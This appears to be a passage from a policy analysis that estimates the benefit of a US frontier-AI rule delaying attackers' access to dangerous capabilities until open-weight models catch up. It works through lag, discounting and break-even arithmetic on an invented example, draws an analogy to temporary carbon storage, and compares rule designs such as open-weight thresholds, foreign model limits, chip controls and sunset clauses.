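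Attackers are also faster when both sides get the same model on the same day. GLM-5.3 could turn a published Firefox fix into an attack within two days, while serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch and longer to disappear from users' computers. Over several years, defenders may gain more, because fixing a flaw permanently disables the exploits that rely on it. Ament and colleagues take no position on which side open-weight models favor overall, and the evidence so far is inconclusive.

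This dispute matters less to the analysis of a US rule than it first seems, because the rule would not stop Z.ai from publishing its weights. Defenders would get the benefits of GLM-5.3 on about the same date with or without the rule. The harm to defenders comes from the limits on closed models. If a rule confines the strongest ones to a few hundred approved organizations, everyone else has to defend themselves with weaker tools until an open-weight model catches up. Any estimate of the rule's risk reduction should subtract the repairs they would otherwise have made.

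## How to calculate the value of a delay

A delay is worth the losses it prevents while it lasts, plus or minus whatever it changes afterward. A first estimate needs four numbers. H is the expected loss per year once anyone can use the capability without safeguards, and e is the share of that loss that the rule prevents while the lag lasts. L is the effective lag in years. T is the horizon, the number of years the analysis covers. (L and T had slightly different meanings in some of the earlier formulas.)

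In the example used from here on, a new closed model gives attackers a capability with a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected annual loss, H, is therefore $10 billion, although the loss in any given year would be either zero or $1 trillion. The rule prevents half the loss (e = 0.5), attackers can use an equally capable open-weight model after six months (L = 0.5), and the analysis covers ten years (T = 10). The six-month lag is near the middle of the measured range, but the other numbers are invented.

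The share e should cover only what the rule adds to voluntary safeguards. If the safeguards alone would let 60% of attackers through and the rule cuts that to 10%, e is 0.5. L should be the full wait of an attacker whom the safeguards stop, because an average that already allows for jailbreaks would count them twice. If H is $10 billion, the 1.3 months of delay that the rule added for the criminal groups described earlier would be worth about $1.1 billion.

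H also depends on whose losses count. The example assumes that the whole $1 trillion loss falls on US residents. If $600 billion of it fell on people abroad, H would be $4 billion in the main total under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis. Cordes suggests treating the full foreign benefit as an upper bound and reducing it to what Americans would be willing to pay to protect people elsewhere.

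### One capability

If the rule's protection never expired, its benefit over the ten years would be

eHT = 0.5 × $10 billion × 10 = $50 billion.

If the protection ends when attackers can use the open-weight model, the benefit is

eHL = 0.5 × $10 billion × 0.5 = $2.5 billion.

An agency that treated this delay as permanent would overstate the benefit by a factor of T/L, which is twenty here, even if its estimates of the danger and the safeguards were perfect.

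The second formula assumes the rule is in force when the closed model appears. If the rule took effect four months later, it would cover only the last two months of the lag, and the benefit would fall to about $0.8 billion.

Most rules would cover some risks that expire and some that don't, so the analyst should calculate them separately. Suppose a fifth of H comes from accidents in the developers' own systems, where open-weight models don't make the rule redundant, and the rest comes from misuse. The accident part is worth 0.5 × $2 billion × 10 = $10 billion, and the misuse part is worth 0.5 × $8 billion × 0.5 = $2 billion. Accidents then account for five-sixths of the benefit. Sorting risks by route can therefore affect the answer more than any refinement of the lag estimate.

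### A new capability every year

Developers will keep releasing stronger models, so a rule that lasts ten years may delay many capabilities. Suppose a closed model introduces a new capability at the start of each year, each capability adds another 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, and an open-weight model matches it after six months. The rule saves $2.5 billion per capability, or $25 billion over the ten years.

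If each benefit were permanent, protection from the first capability would last ten years, protection from the next would last nine, and so on down to one. That adds up to 55 years of protection, worth $275 billion at $5 billion a year. Treating the delays as permanent now overstates the benefit elevenfold instead of twentyfold, because fewer of the ten years remain when the later capabilities arrive.

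The $25 billion depends heavily on the assumption that every capability adds the same new risk. By the tenth year, the ten capabilities together would create a nearly 10% yearly chance of disaster. That might be right if one model helps attackers with power grids, the next with pathogens and another with banks. But if each new model is only somewhat better at hacking than the last, attackers who already have last year's model gain less from this year's. If the first capability adds 1% and each of the other nine adds only 0.2%, the rule saves $2.5 billion on the first and $0.5 billion on each of the others, for a total of $7 billion.

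An analyst should list the capabilities expected over the period and the danger each would add. Counting model releases would be a poor substitute because most releases don't bring a new kind of danger.

### Credit for better defenses

A delay may also reduce the losses that come after it. In the single-delay case, attackers have the capability without safeguards for the remaining nine and a half years, and the expected loss over that time is $95 billion. If the delay lets defenders cut those losses by a share a, the total benefit is

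eHL + aH(T − L).

With a = 0.1, the extra benefit is $9.5 billion and the total is $12 billion. A 10% improvement in defense is worth almost four times as much as the delay itself, because it lasts much longer.

That makes *a* the easiest number to abuse. It should include only defenses that would not have existed without the rule. If companies would have achieved seven of the ten percentage points anyway, through a voluntary program such as Glasswing or ordinary security work, only three count toward *a*, and the extra benefit is $2.85 billion. Defenses can also decay. If the repairs lose their value after three years because attackers have moved on to new flaws, the full 10% is worth $3 billion instead of $9.5 billion.

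The term is negative if the rule keeps the strongest closed models from so many defenders that later losses rise. A 2.6% rise in those losses would cost $2.5 billion and cancel the benefit of the delay.

### Horizon and discounting

Under the 2003 circular, the period of analysis should be long enough to include all the important benefits and costs. The choice of period hardly matters for a single delay, since its value, eHL, doesn't depend on T. But a long period favors any benefit the analyst has assumed to be permanent. Extending the period to 20 years would leave the value of the delay at $2.5 billion while raising the supposedly permanent benefit from $50 billion to $100 billion and the credit for better defenses from $9.5 billion to $19.5 billion.

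Agencies must also discount, giving less weight to benefits and costs that come later. Under the circular, they should calculate net benefits at both 3% and 7% a year, after inflation. The 7% rate is based on returns in private markets. Cordes calculates that it implies a market return of about 14% before tax and inflation, which he thinks is too high. The 2023 version of the circular, since rescinded, used a default of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Cordes, reviewing that draft, thought 3% was more defensible, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives.

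If a benefit arrives evenly over T years and the discount rate is r, the analyst replaces T with

(1 − exp(−rT)) / r.

At 3%, ten years count as about 8.6, and at 7% they count as about 7.2.

| Case | Undiscounted | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability, treated as permanent | $50 billion | $43 billion | $36 billion |
| One delay | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| One delay, with later losses cut by 10% | $12 billion | $10.6 billion | $9.2 billion |
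| Ten delays, one a year | $25 billion | $22 billion | $18 billion |
| Ten capabilities, each treated as permanent | $275 billion | $227 billion | $177 billion |

Discounting barely changes the value of the single delay, because its whole benefit arrives within six months. It slightly raises the delay's value relative to permanent protection, from 5% with no discounting to almost 7% at a 7% discount rate. But no plausible rate would make the delay worth nearly as much as permanent protection, so disputes over the rate matter much less here than in climate policy.

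### Break-even analysis

The 1% chance in the example is a guess, and a real agency would have little more to go on. For benefits that an agency can't put a figure on, the circular recommends break-even or "threshold" analysis. The question is "how small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule would yield no net benefit. Here the analyst can turn it into a question about probability. If a rule costs C in total and D is the size of the loss, the yearly probability at which it breaks even is

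p = C / (D × M),

where M is the number of years of full exposure to the danger that the rule removes. For permanent protection, M is eT, or five years. For one delay it is eL, or a quarter of a year.

| Case | M, in years | Break-even yearly probability | Break-even loss if the probability is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 5 | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| One delay | 0.25 | 2% | $2 trillion |
| One delay, with later losses cut by 10% | 1.2 | 0.42% | $417 billion |
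| Ten delays, one a year | 2.5 | 0.2% for each capability | $200 billion |

The table assumes that the rule costs $5 billion over its lifetime. An official who accepts the 1% estimate should support the rule if it is permanent or if it delays ten such capabilities, and oppose it if it delays only one. Even perfect safeguards (e = 1) would only raise the benefit of a single delay to $5 billion, equal to the rule's cost.

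Break-even analysis gives people a specific probability to argue about, though it doesn't show whether the actual probability is above 2%. A yearly probability of 2% means one trillion-dollar disaster every 50 years on average, and 0.2% means one every 500. Because the rule has an effect only during the lag, the value of a single delay depends on the chance of a disaster in those six months, which is 1% at the break-even point.

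The costs must cover the same period as the benefits. Suppose the $5 billion is spent on safeguards for one capability, at $500 million a year for ten years. Only the first six months of spending, $250 million, buys any protection. The benefit in those months is ten times the cost, the same ratio as if the protection were permanent. The rule fails the test because it keeps costing money for nine and a half years after the benefit ends. If instead most of the cost is a one-time expense, such as building a testing center, ending the rule early would save little.

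### Longer and shorter lags

The benefit of a delay is proportional to the lag, so each extra month adds the same amount.

| Effective lag | One delay | Ten delays | Break-even, one delay | Break-even, ten delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion | 4% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | $3.75 billion | $37.5 billion | 1.3% | 0.13% |
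| 12 months | $5 billion | $50 billion | 1% | 0.1% |

The rule easily covers its $5 billion cost at every lag in the table if it delays ten capabilities, but with only one capability it breaks even only at 12 months. Either way, knowing whether the lag is five months or six wouldn't help an agency much. With a 12-month lag and a new capability every year, the rule is always holding back exactly one capability, so the ten delays together are worth $50 billion, the same as permanent protection against one.

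The rule's benefit is not proportional to the lag when the danger declines over time, as in the previous section's model of defenders who adapt steadily. If defenders finish adapting within a year, the expected loss without the rule is $5 billion. The rule prevents an average of $1.94 billion of that loss across the four scenarios for the future lag. Using the scenarios' average lag of 7.5 months instead gives $2.15 billion, about 11% too high.

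Using average inputs also gives the wrong expected benefit when the inputs are correlated. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow, with a lag of three months and an H of $5 billion, or fast, with a lag of nine months and an H of $15 billion. The average lag is still six months and the average H is still $10 billion, but the expected benefit is $3.1 billion instead of $2.5 billion, because the delay is longer when the danger is greater. If fast progress raised the danger but shortened the lag, the expected benefit would be lower than $2.5 billion.

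For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, the circular calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, which in practice means giving each input a range of values with probabilities attached and running the calculation many times. Even a rough version shows which inputs matter. If the yearly probability is between 0.1% and 3%, e is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the lag is between three and 12 months, the benefit of one delay is between $50 million and $24 billion. The probability accounts for a factor of 30, while e and the lag account for a factor of four each. An agency with limited time would learn more from studying how likely the disaster is and whether the safeguards work than from measuring the lag again.

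### Postponed and avoided catastrophes

The formulas above treat losses as repeatable, so they ignore an objection critics may raise, that a delay only moves the disaster to a later date. This is reasonable for bank fraud, since criminals who steal a billion dollars this year can do it again next year, and six months without fraud is a real saving whatever happens later. But some catastrophes can happen only once, or would change the world so much that a second one hardly makes sense, and delaying one of these from March to November achieves little.

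A hazard rate helps to separate the two. If a catastrophe arrives at random with a constant yearly hazard h, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − exp(−hT).

With h at 1% and T at ten years, the chance without the rule is 9.5%. The rule removes a quarter of a year of exposure, which lowers the chance to 1 − exp(−h(T − eL)), or 9.3%. The exact difference is 0.23 percentage points, worth about $2.3 billion, slightly less than the $2.5 billion from the simpler formula.

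A higher hazard changes the result because a catastrophe the rule prevents during the lag counts as avoided only if none happens in the rest of the ten years. The chance that none happens is exp(−h(T − eL)).

| Yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in ten years without the rule | Reduction from one delay | Share of prevented catastrophes that stay avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.02 points | 99% |
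| 1% | 9.5% | 0.23 points | 91% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.93 points | 38% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 0.09 points | Less than 1% |

In this example, a delay therefore reduces the chance of catastrophe most when the danger is serious but far from certain. At a hazard of 50%, a six-month delay almost always postpones the catastrophe rather than preventing it. People may see little value in a delay either because they think disaster is nearly inevitable or because they think it is very unlikely.

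Postponing a catastrophe still has value. If the annual hazard h stays constant, the next catastrophe comes on average 1/h years after the one averted. That is two years at a hazard of 50%, and a century at 1%, which for most purposes is as good as avoiding the catastrophe. Even two more years of ordinary life for a whole population would be worth a great deal, but a calculation that counts only whether the disaster happened by year ten would leave that value out.

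Whether the danger ends on a fixed date matters just as much. Suppose a danger lasts five years, until a good defense exists. If defenders will finish on the same date regardless of the rule, a six-month delay shortens the dangerous period and lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.24 points. If they start work only when the open-weight model appears, the whole dangerous period moves six months later, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same for the attackers the rule delayed. A government that waits for an open-weight release before funding any defenses could therefore lose most of the delay's benefit.

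The formula also assumes that attacks arrive at random, but some attackers may be ready and waiting for the capability. If a group would strike within a week of getting a good enough model, a six-month delay only postpones the attack by six months, unless the police catch the group or its target improves its defenses in the meantime.

Discounting can make a delay look like a large gain even when it prevents no loss. If a $1 trillion loss is certain, delaying it by six months seems to be worth about $15 billion at a 3% discount rate and more than $30 billion at 7%, although the same people suffer the same loss. The circular requires a schedule of benefits and costs by year in undiscounted dollars. That schedule would show the full loss moving from one year to the next, so a reader could see that the rule had not prevented it.

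### A comparison with temporary carbon storage

Climate economists have argued about a similar problem for years. A new forest takes carbon dioxide out of the air, but a fire may put it back 50 years later. Governments and companies need to know what this temporary storage is worth, and in particular whether it can offset burning fossil fuels, which adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere permanently.

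Groom and Venmans (2023), in *The social value of offsets*, found that temporary storage always has some value. They estimated that storing two to three tonnes of carbon in a forest for 50 years compensates for emitting one tonne. Groom and Venmans (2024), in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, set out the reasoning. The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the total discounted damage that one more tonne will do. Storing a tonne until year τ is the same as removing it permanently today and emitting it again in year τ, so its value is

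SCC today − exp(−rτ) × SCC in year τ.

All the damage after the release cancels out, leaving only the damage avoided during storage. The benefit of a delay can be calculated the same way. Permanent protection from today is worth eHT, and permanent protection that starts after the lag is worth eH(T − L), so the delay is worth the difference, eHL.

Groom and Venmans express the value of storage as a percentage of the value of permanent removal. With no risk of failure, ten years of storage is worth 10%, 50 years is worth 44% and 100 years is worth 70%. These percentages don't require an estimate of how much damage a degree of warming does, because that number appears in both values and cancels out. H cancels out of the AI calculation in the same way, so one delay in the example is worth L/T, or 5%, of permanent protection whether H is $1 billion or $100 billion. Officials can therefore agree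 on what share of the claimed benefit expires even if they disagree about the size of the danger.

The percentage depends on the horizon. An older method of carbon accounting divides the years of storage by 100, so 50 years count as half. Groom and Venmans object that this ignores everything after the first century, as if the discount rate then became infinite. The ten-year horizon used here has the same weakness. With a 100-year horizon, the same six-month delay would be worth 0.5% of permanent protection, but its dollar value would still be $2.5 billion. An agency should therefore always give the dollar figure beside the percentage.

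Their way of handling unreliable projects also carries over. They treat the yearly risks that a forest burns down, or would have existed anyway, as additions to the discount rate. When those risks add up to 6% a year, a supposedly permanent project falls to 14% of the value of a reliable one, while a ten-year project only falls from 10% to 7%. Theft of a model's weights would likewise reduce the value of a permanent rule more than that of a short delay, which has less time to fail. With a 20% yearly hazard of someone stealing and posting the weights, the permanent benefit in the example would fall from $50 billion to about $22 billion, but the benefit of the single delay would only fall from $2.5 billion to $2.4 billion.

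*Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions* (Brander and Broekhoff, 2023) objects to treating temporary and permanent storage as equivalent. Slides by Brander and Broekhoff (2023) give the arithmetic. Removing one tonne and later releasing it leaves cumulative emissions unchanged, but discounting counts the later release as less than one tonne, which creates an apparent net removal. A company that emitted a tonne and bought this storage could not truthfully claim to have added nothing. Brander and Broekhoff accept that temporary storage can reduce peak warming and allow more time for permanent measures.

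Groom and Venmans reply that the objection considers only the long run and leaves out the people who benefit from cooler temperatures in the meantime. By the same logic, they argue, governments could ignore methane, which mostly leaves the atmosphere within about 20 years but does immense damage before then. They also show that temporary storage is worth nothing if the government cares only about meeting a temperature target at the lowest cost and the storage ends before the target date. Balmford, Keshav and colleagues describe that view in *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits* (2023) but don't share it.

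Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. The single delay in the example prevents $2.5 billion of expected losses, and an agency can count them as a benefit. But if Congress had set a target that no amateur should be able to get help with a biological weapon in 2035, a delay that ended in 2028 would contribute nothing to that target unless the delay had led to better defenses. An agency also could not use a six-month delay to justify permitting something that permanently raised the risk, which would be the AI equivalent of the offset that Brander and Broekhoff criticize.

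*Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes* notes that storing carbon may delay peak warming without lowering it if the carbon is released before the world reaches net-zero emissions. Storage that lasts beyond the peak does more good, just as an AI delay does more good if it lasts until defenders are ready. *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* proposes using temporary storage to offset methane, whose effects are also temporary. Similarly, a short AI delay is best suited to a short-lived danger, such as a browser flaw that most users will have patched within a month.

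The comparison fails in several places, mostly in ways that make an AI delay worth less. A landowner can renew carbon storage. If another forest starts growing whenever one burns down, the series of temporary projects has the same effect on temperature as one permanent removal. But nobody can renew an AI delay after the weights are public. The ten delays in the example protect against ten different capabilities for six months each, rather than against one capability for five years.

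Carbon contracts also give the buyer someone to hold responsible. Groom and Venmans propose that a forest owner store several tonnes of carbon for 50 years and then owe nothing, with an option to renew. The foreign laboratory that ends an AI delay has no contract with the US government and may publish its model at any time.

Carbon and AI capabilities also differ in how they cause damage. One more tonne of carbon does a small, fairly predictable amount of harm, which grows as the planet warms, so storage can be more valuable later. An AI capability may do no harm for years and then cause a disaster, and the danger from a particular capability usually shrinks as defenders adapt.

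## Rule designs that would lengthen or shorten the benefit

Under Circular A-4, agencies should compare their rules with the alternatives. For a frontier AI rule, that comparison can include how long each design would keep reducing risk. The designs can be compared using the previous section's invented example, in which a rule prevents half of a $10 billion expected annual loss until an open-weight model catches up after six months. That benefit is worth $2.5 billion, and each extra month before the model catches up would add about $420 million.

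### Closed models only

The simplest design requires testing and safeguards from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework would also exempt them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

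One objection is that the protection against misuse ends once open-weight models catch up. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (July 2026) argued that a chip shortage and a crackdown on distillation might slow Chinese laboratories' efforts to catch up with Mythos, but that this "buys months, or a year at most". That estimate has held up well so far, since GLM-5.3 matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview within months.

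The Economist also thinks a permanent restriction would be bad even if it worked. A few organizations with access to several generations of unreleased models would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in capability when the models came out. It prefers an evaluation period followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions, with an industry body doing the technical work under government oversight, as in finance and electric power. This would be a closed-model rule with a deliberately short delay. The rule could still reduce accidents in the developers' own systems after the delay ended, if the evaluation covered them.

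### A threshold that rises with open-weight models

A closed-model rule can also be designed to adjust as open-weight models improve. The Biden administration's Commerce Department wrote such a rule in January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which was the first US export control on model weights. It required a license to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly twice as many as the most advanced models of the time had used.

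The rule exempted all published weights because Commerce judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks at that point. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. Commerce based this exemption on a marginal-risk argument, reasoning that nobody who wanted to threaten US security would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was freely available.

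If training operations are the measure of power, the threshold in effect is

max(10²⁶, C),

where C is the number of operations used to train the largest open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the second term made no difference in January 2025. If a developer had later published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would have tripled that day, and every closed model below it would have dropped out of the rule without any action by Commerce.

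The clause never had a chance to work because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. Most companies would have had to start complying two days later.

An agency that revived the idea would need a better measure than training operations. A laboratory that trains efficiently can match a closed model with far less computing, and the threshold would then remain unchanged after the protection had ended. A capability test avoids this problem, but the outcome depends heavily on which test the rule uses. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which measures finding flaws, but trailed it by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, which measures exploiting them. A clause tied to CyberGym would have released Mythos 5 from the rule in August, while one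 tied to ExploitBench would have kept it covered.

The exemption should also apply only to duties that an open-weight match makes redundant, which are mostly those against misuse and theft. The January 2025 rule dealt only with exports, but in a broader rule the same clause could excuse a developer from containing its own test agents because a lab in Beijing had published a comparable open-weight model.

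### Covering American open-weight releases

A rule could require the same tests before an American company publishes weights. The added delay depends on who would publish first. In early December 2026 it would be almost none, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. But if an American open-weight model would match a dangerous closed one after four months and a Chinese model after six, holding back the American release would add two months of delay, worth about $830 million in the example. The requirement would matter even more if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing.

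AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against rules of this kind because a company that gives up control of its model cannot easily comply with licensing and liability rules written for companies that keep control. It also objects to exemptions based on cost or computing, since an open-weight developer that crosses the threshold suddenly faces uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. The essay proposes permitting open releases by default and restricting them only when the risk is unacceptable and no cheaper measure would reduce it.

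The essay's August 2025 claim that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages" poorly describes the hacking models that followed. Its argument about compliance is more durable. The essay also accepts that developers might have to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI, and document their decision. A modest rule on American open-weight models would require little more. Özcan and colleagues go further and propose tiers that set how openly a developer may release a model based on its demonstrated safety.

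Business opposition to restricting open-weight models is strong. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, notes that none of the signatories of a July letter defending open weights sells access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The signatories warned that "premature restrictions" could drive more users to Chinese systems, according to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. The signatories have a commercial interest in free models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in selling closed ones.

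A rule could meet the objection by reversing the January 2025 clause and requiring review of an American release only if it would be more capable than every open-weight model already available. Most releases would then need no review. Something similar may happen informally under the White House framework. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relaying American reports, says that exempt open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities rise sharply.

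The opposite approach is to encourage American companies to publish more. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) notes that the leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. It proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American models instead of starting with Qwen or DeepSeek.

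How much the proposal would shorten the delay depends on the release schedule. If American weights came out a year after the closed model and Chinese ones after six months, the proposal would not shorten the delay. If the American weights came out after three months, the proposal would cost $1.25 billion in the example. With a published schedule, defenders would at least know when to be ready, which they don't know with a Chinese release.

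### Limits on foreign open-weight models

The government could instead restrict what Americans do with foreign models. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) argues that policymakers should look at what Chinese systems can do, not only how far behind they are. A model that can run a hacking campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better. In his view, policy based on relative rankings encourages complacency when the US lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

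In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler proposes that the government first test Chinese models and publish the results, then develop standards, and then use Commerce's powers over information technology from foreign adversaries to stop American companies from hosting the models. He does not want an immediate ban, because no ban can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Commerce used these powers in 2024 to prohibit the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to prohibit a whole category, Chinese technology in internet-connected cars.

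Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes letting any model into the American market if it passes tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. An advantage is that this treats American and Chinese developers alike.

Either design would do more to protect Americans who use Chinese models than to stop people who attack with them. A criminal abroad can rent the same model from a foreign host or run a downloaded copy. Remler's main worries include hidden instructions that hijack a model and the spread of Chinese propaganda. He also cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 wrote severely insecure code up to 50% more often when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An analyst should count protection from these risks separately from any delay to attackers. If a hosting limit delayed a fifth of attackers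 by one month, it would be worth about $83 million in the example.

Banning the download itself would reach more people, but the law makes that hard. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) explains that putting a company on Commerce's Entity List restricts exports to it but does not stop an American from downloading its model. Z.ai, for example, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The main emergency powers statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout concludes that limits on services and transactions are the most likely to survive in court.

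He opposes restrictions on open models anyway, because he thinks they would mainly protect a few American companies from competition and deny defenders cheap tools. He would rather have companies that sell model access detect and stop abuse. That is good advice for dealing with distillation and misuse of closed models, but it would not help against a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server.

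Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026 that his company had limited its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted defenders, but that others had then published open-weight models a few months behind. He expected the next one, GLM-5.3, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Lambert, who defends open models, thought this sort of alarm was exaggerated. In early October he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the industry handles software. The disclosures fit Brockman's forecast too, but they don't show how many attacks an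 open-weight model made possible, which is the number a cost-benefit analysis needs.

### What Washington considered and declined

Officials had tried to restrict Chinese models before the summer of 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports four attempts from the previous year. Officials proposed adding several laboratories to the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making American hosts liable for breaches, and applying supply-chain rules to open-source models. Colleagues blocked all four proposals because they feared harming innovation.

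Kimi K3 revived the idea. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The administration still defended open weights in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, relaying New York Times reporting, says senior officials also discussed a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

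Washington's decision on a ban was not clear-cut. On 28 August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described a ban as still under consideration, while Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

Congress has been considering narrower measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A provision in the Senate's defense bill would keep models from ten named Chinese developers out of the Defense Department, along with any model substantially derived from them. Neither was law in mid-October.

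The latest idea is to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from 20 November, says that officials have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to do this on their websites. It wasn't clear whether the plan was gaining support, and the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its open models. Disclosure and procurement rules might change which models American businesses choose, but they would not delay an attacker.

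### Chips and distillation

Controls on chips and distillation could delay the open-weight release itself, which would lengthen the lag for every capability and every kind of attacker. If ending distillation added three months to the lag, which is the central guess given earlier, the gain would be $1.25 billion for the one capability in the example. Remler wants tighter chip controls, closer coordination among American developers and sanctions on companies that distill American models.

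Anthropic has already done part of this without a rule. Zhou reports that in October it introduced new defenses that restrict changes to conversation histories, detect bulk extraction and charge for some malicious requests. The company says these cut the volume of reasoning text that others could extract by 90% to 99%, but lost it some revenue and inconvenienced legitimate customers. It also warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other providers did the same. A federal requirement would therefore add most by covering the providers that have not acted, and Anthropic's own measures belong in the baseline.

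The main objection to export controls is that they encourage China to replace what it can't buy. Stout cites a study of a 2007 US export rule aimed at China. The rule reduced imports of the controlled goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in those technologies. If AI chips follow the same pattern, the controls would lengthen the lag in the early years of a frontier AI rule and might shorten it later. Political support for the controls is also uncertain. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI has stopped pushing for them.

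### An agreement with China

The US and Chinese governments could agree to stop their companies from publishing the weights of models that pass a short list of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as building complete exploits for widely used software. This design would most directly bind the laboratories whose open-weight models are now ending the lag.

Some of the usual problems with arms control would be easier to solve here. Each side would notice a breach almost at once, because publishing weights is a public act. China's government could probably enforce its side. Remler writes that no Chinese company has the political space to refuse a request from the Communist Party, and Beijing's draft export controls may give it a legal means of doing so. But the injured side could not undo a breach. The two governments would also have to agree on the tests, and a developer in a third country,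 such as France's Mistral, which is known for open-weight models, could publish an equivalent model.

Beijing might not want such an agreement, because free models spread Chinese technology and, according to Remler, the party's influence. The agreement would also have little to build on internationally. Özcan and colleagues found no consensus on open-weight models in 2025. That year, 64 signatories at the Paris AI summit endorsed open-source AI without addressing the most advanced systems, and the United States and Britain did not sign.

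An agreement between governments could be worth far more than any other way of lengthening the lag, if they kept to it. In the example, extending the lag from six months to two years would add $7.5 billion to the rule's benefit. With a 10% chance that the governments sign the agreement and keep to it, the expected gain is $750 million.

### Paying for adaptation

A rule that gives defenders early access and time can also come with funding. The money might pay open-source maintainers to check and repair flaws found with closed models, or help hospitals and water utilities install the updates.

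In the example, each 1% cut in the losses that come after the lag ends is worth $950 million, more than two extra months of lag would be worth. Repairs also protect against misuse by anyone, including thieves and users of a Chinese model that no US rule covers, and they remain useful even if the lag estimate is badly wrong.

Congress could also fund repairs without regulating any developer, so the analyst has to compare the rule plus funding against funding alone. If the rule accounts for three percentage points of the cut in later losses, as in the earlier example, it adds $2.85 billion to the benefit. Given Glasswing's backlog, the money should go to repairs rather than more scanning.

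### Ending a rule when the lag changes

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It is simple, but a date chosen in 2026 would depend on a guess about how fast open-weight models will improve. A clause tied to measurements could do better, in one of two ways.

The first design ends particular duties when an open-weight model matches the closed one on the relevant test. In the example, each month of the rule before the match prevents about $420 million of losses and, if the developer spends $500 million a year on compliance, costs about $42 million. Ending the duty a month too early therefore loses a net $380 million or so, about nine times as much as ending it a month too late. The clause should require strong evidence of a match, such as agreement between two government institutes, and an agency can reasonably wait a few months for it.

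The second is to review the whole rule if the lag falls below a set length. Suppose one new capability arrives each year, H is the expected annual loss from each, e is the share the rule prevents and c is the rule's annual cost. The rule breaks even when the lag is

L = c / (eH).

With the figures above, that is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If the danger were ten times smaller, it would be a year. A legislator who proposes a six-month trigger is therefore assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that the danger is a certain size.

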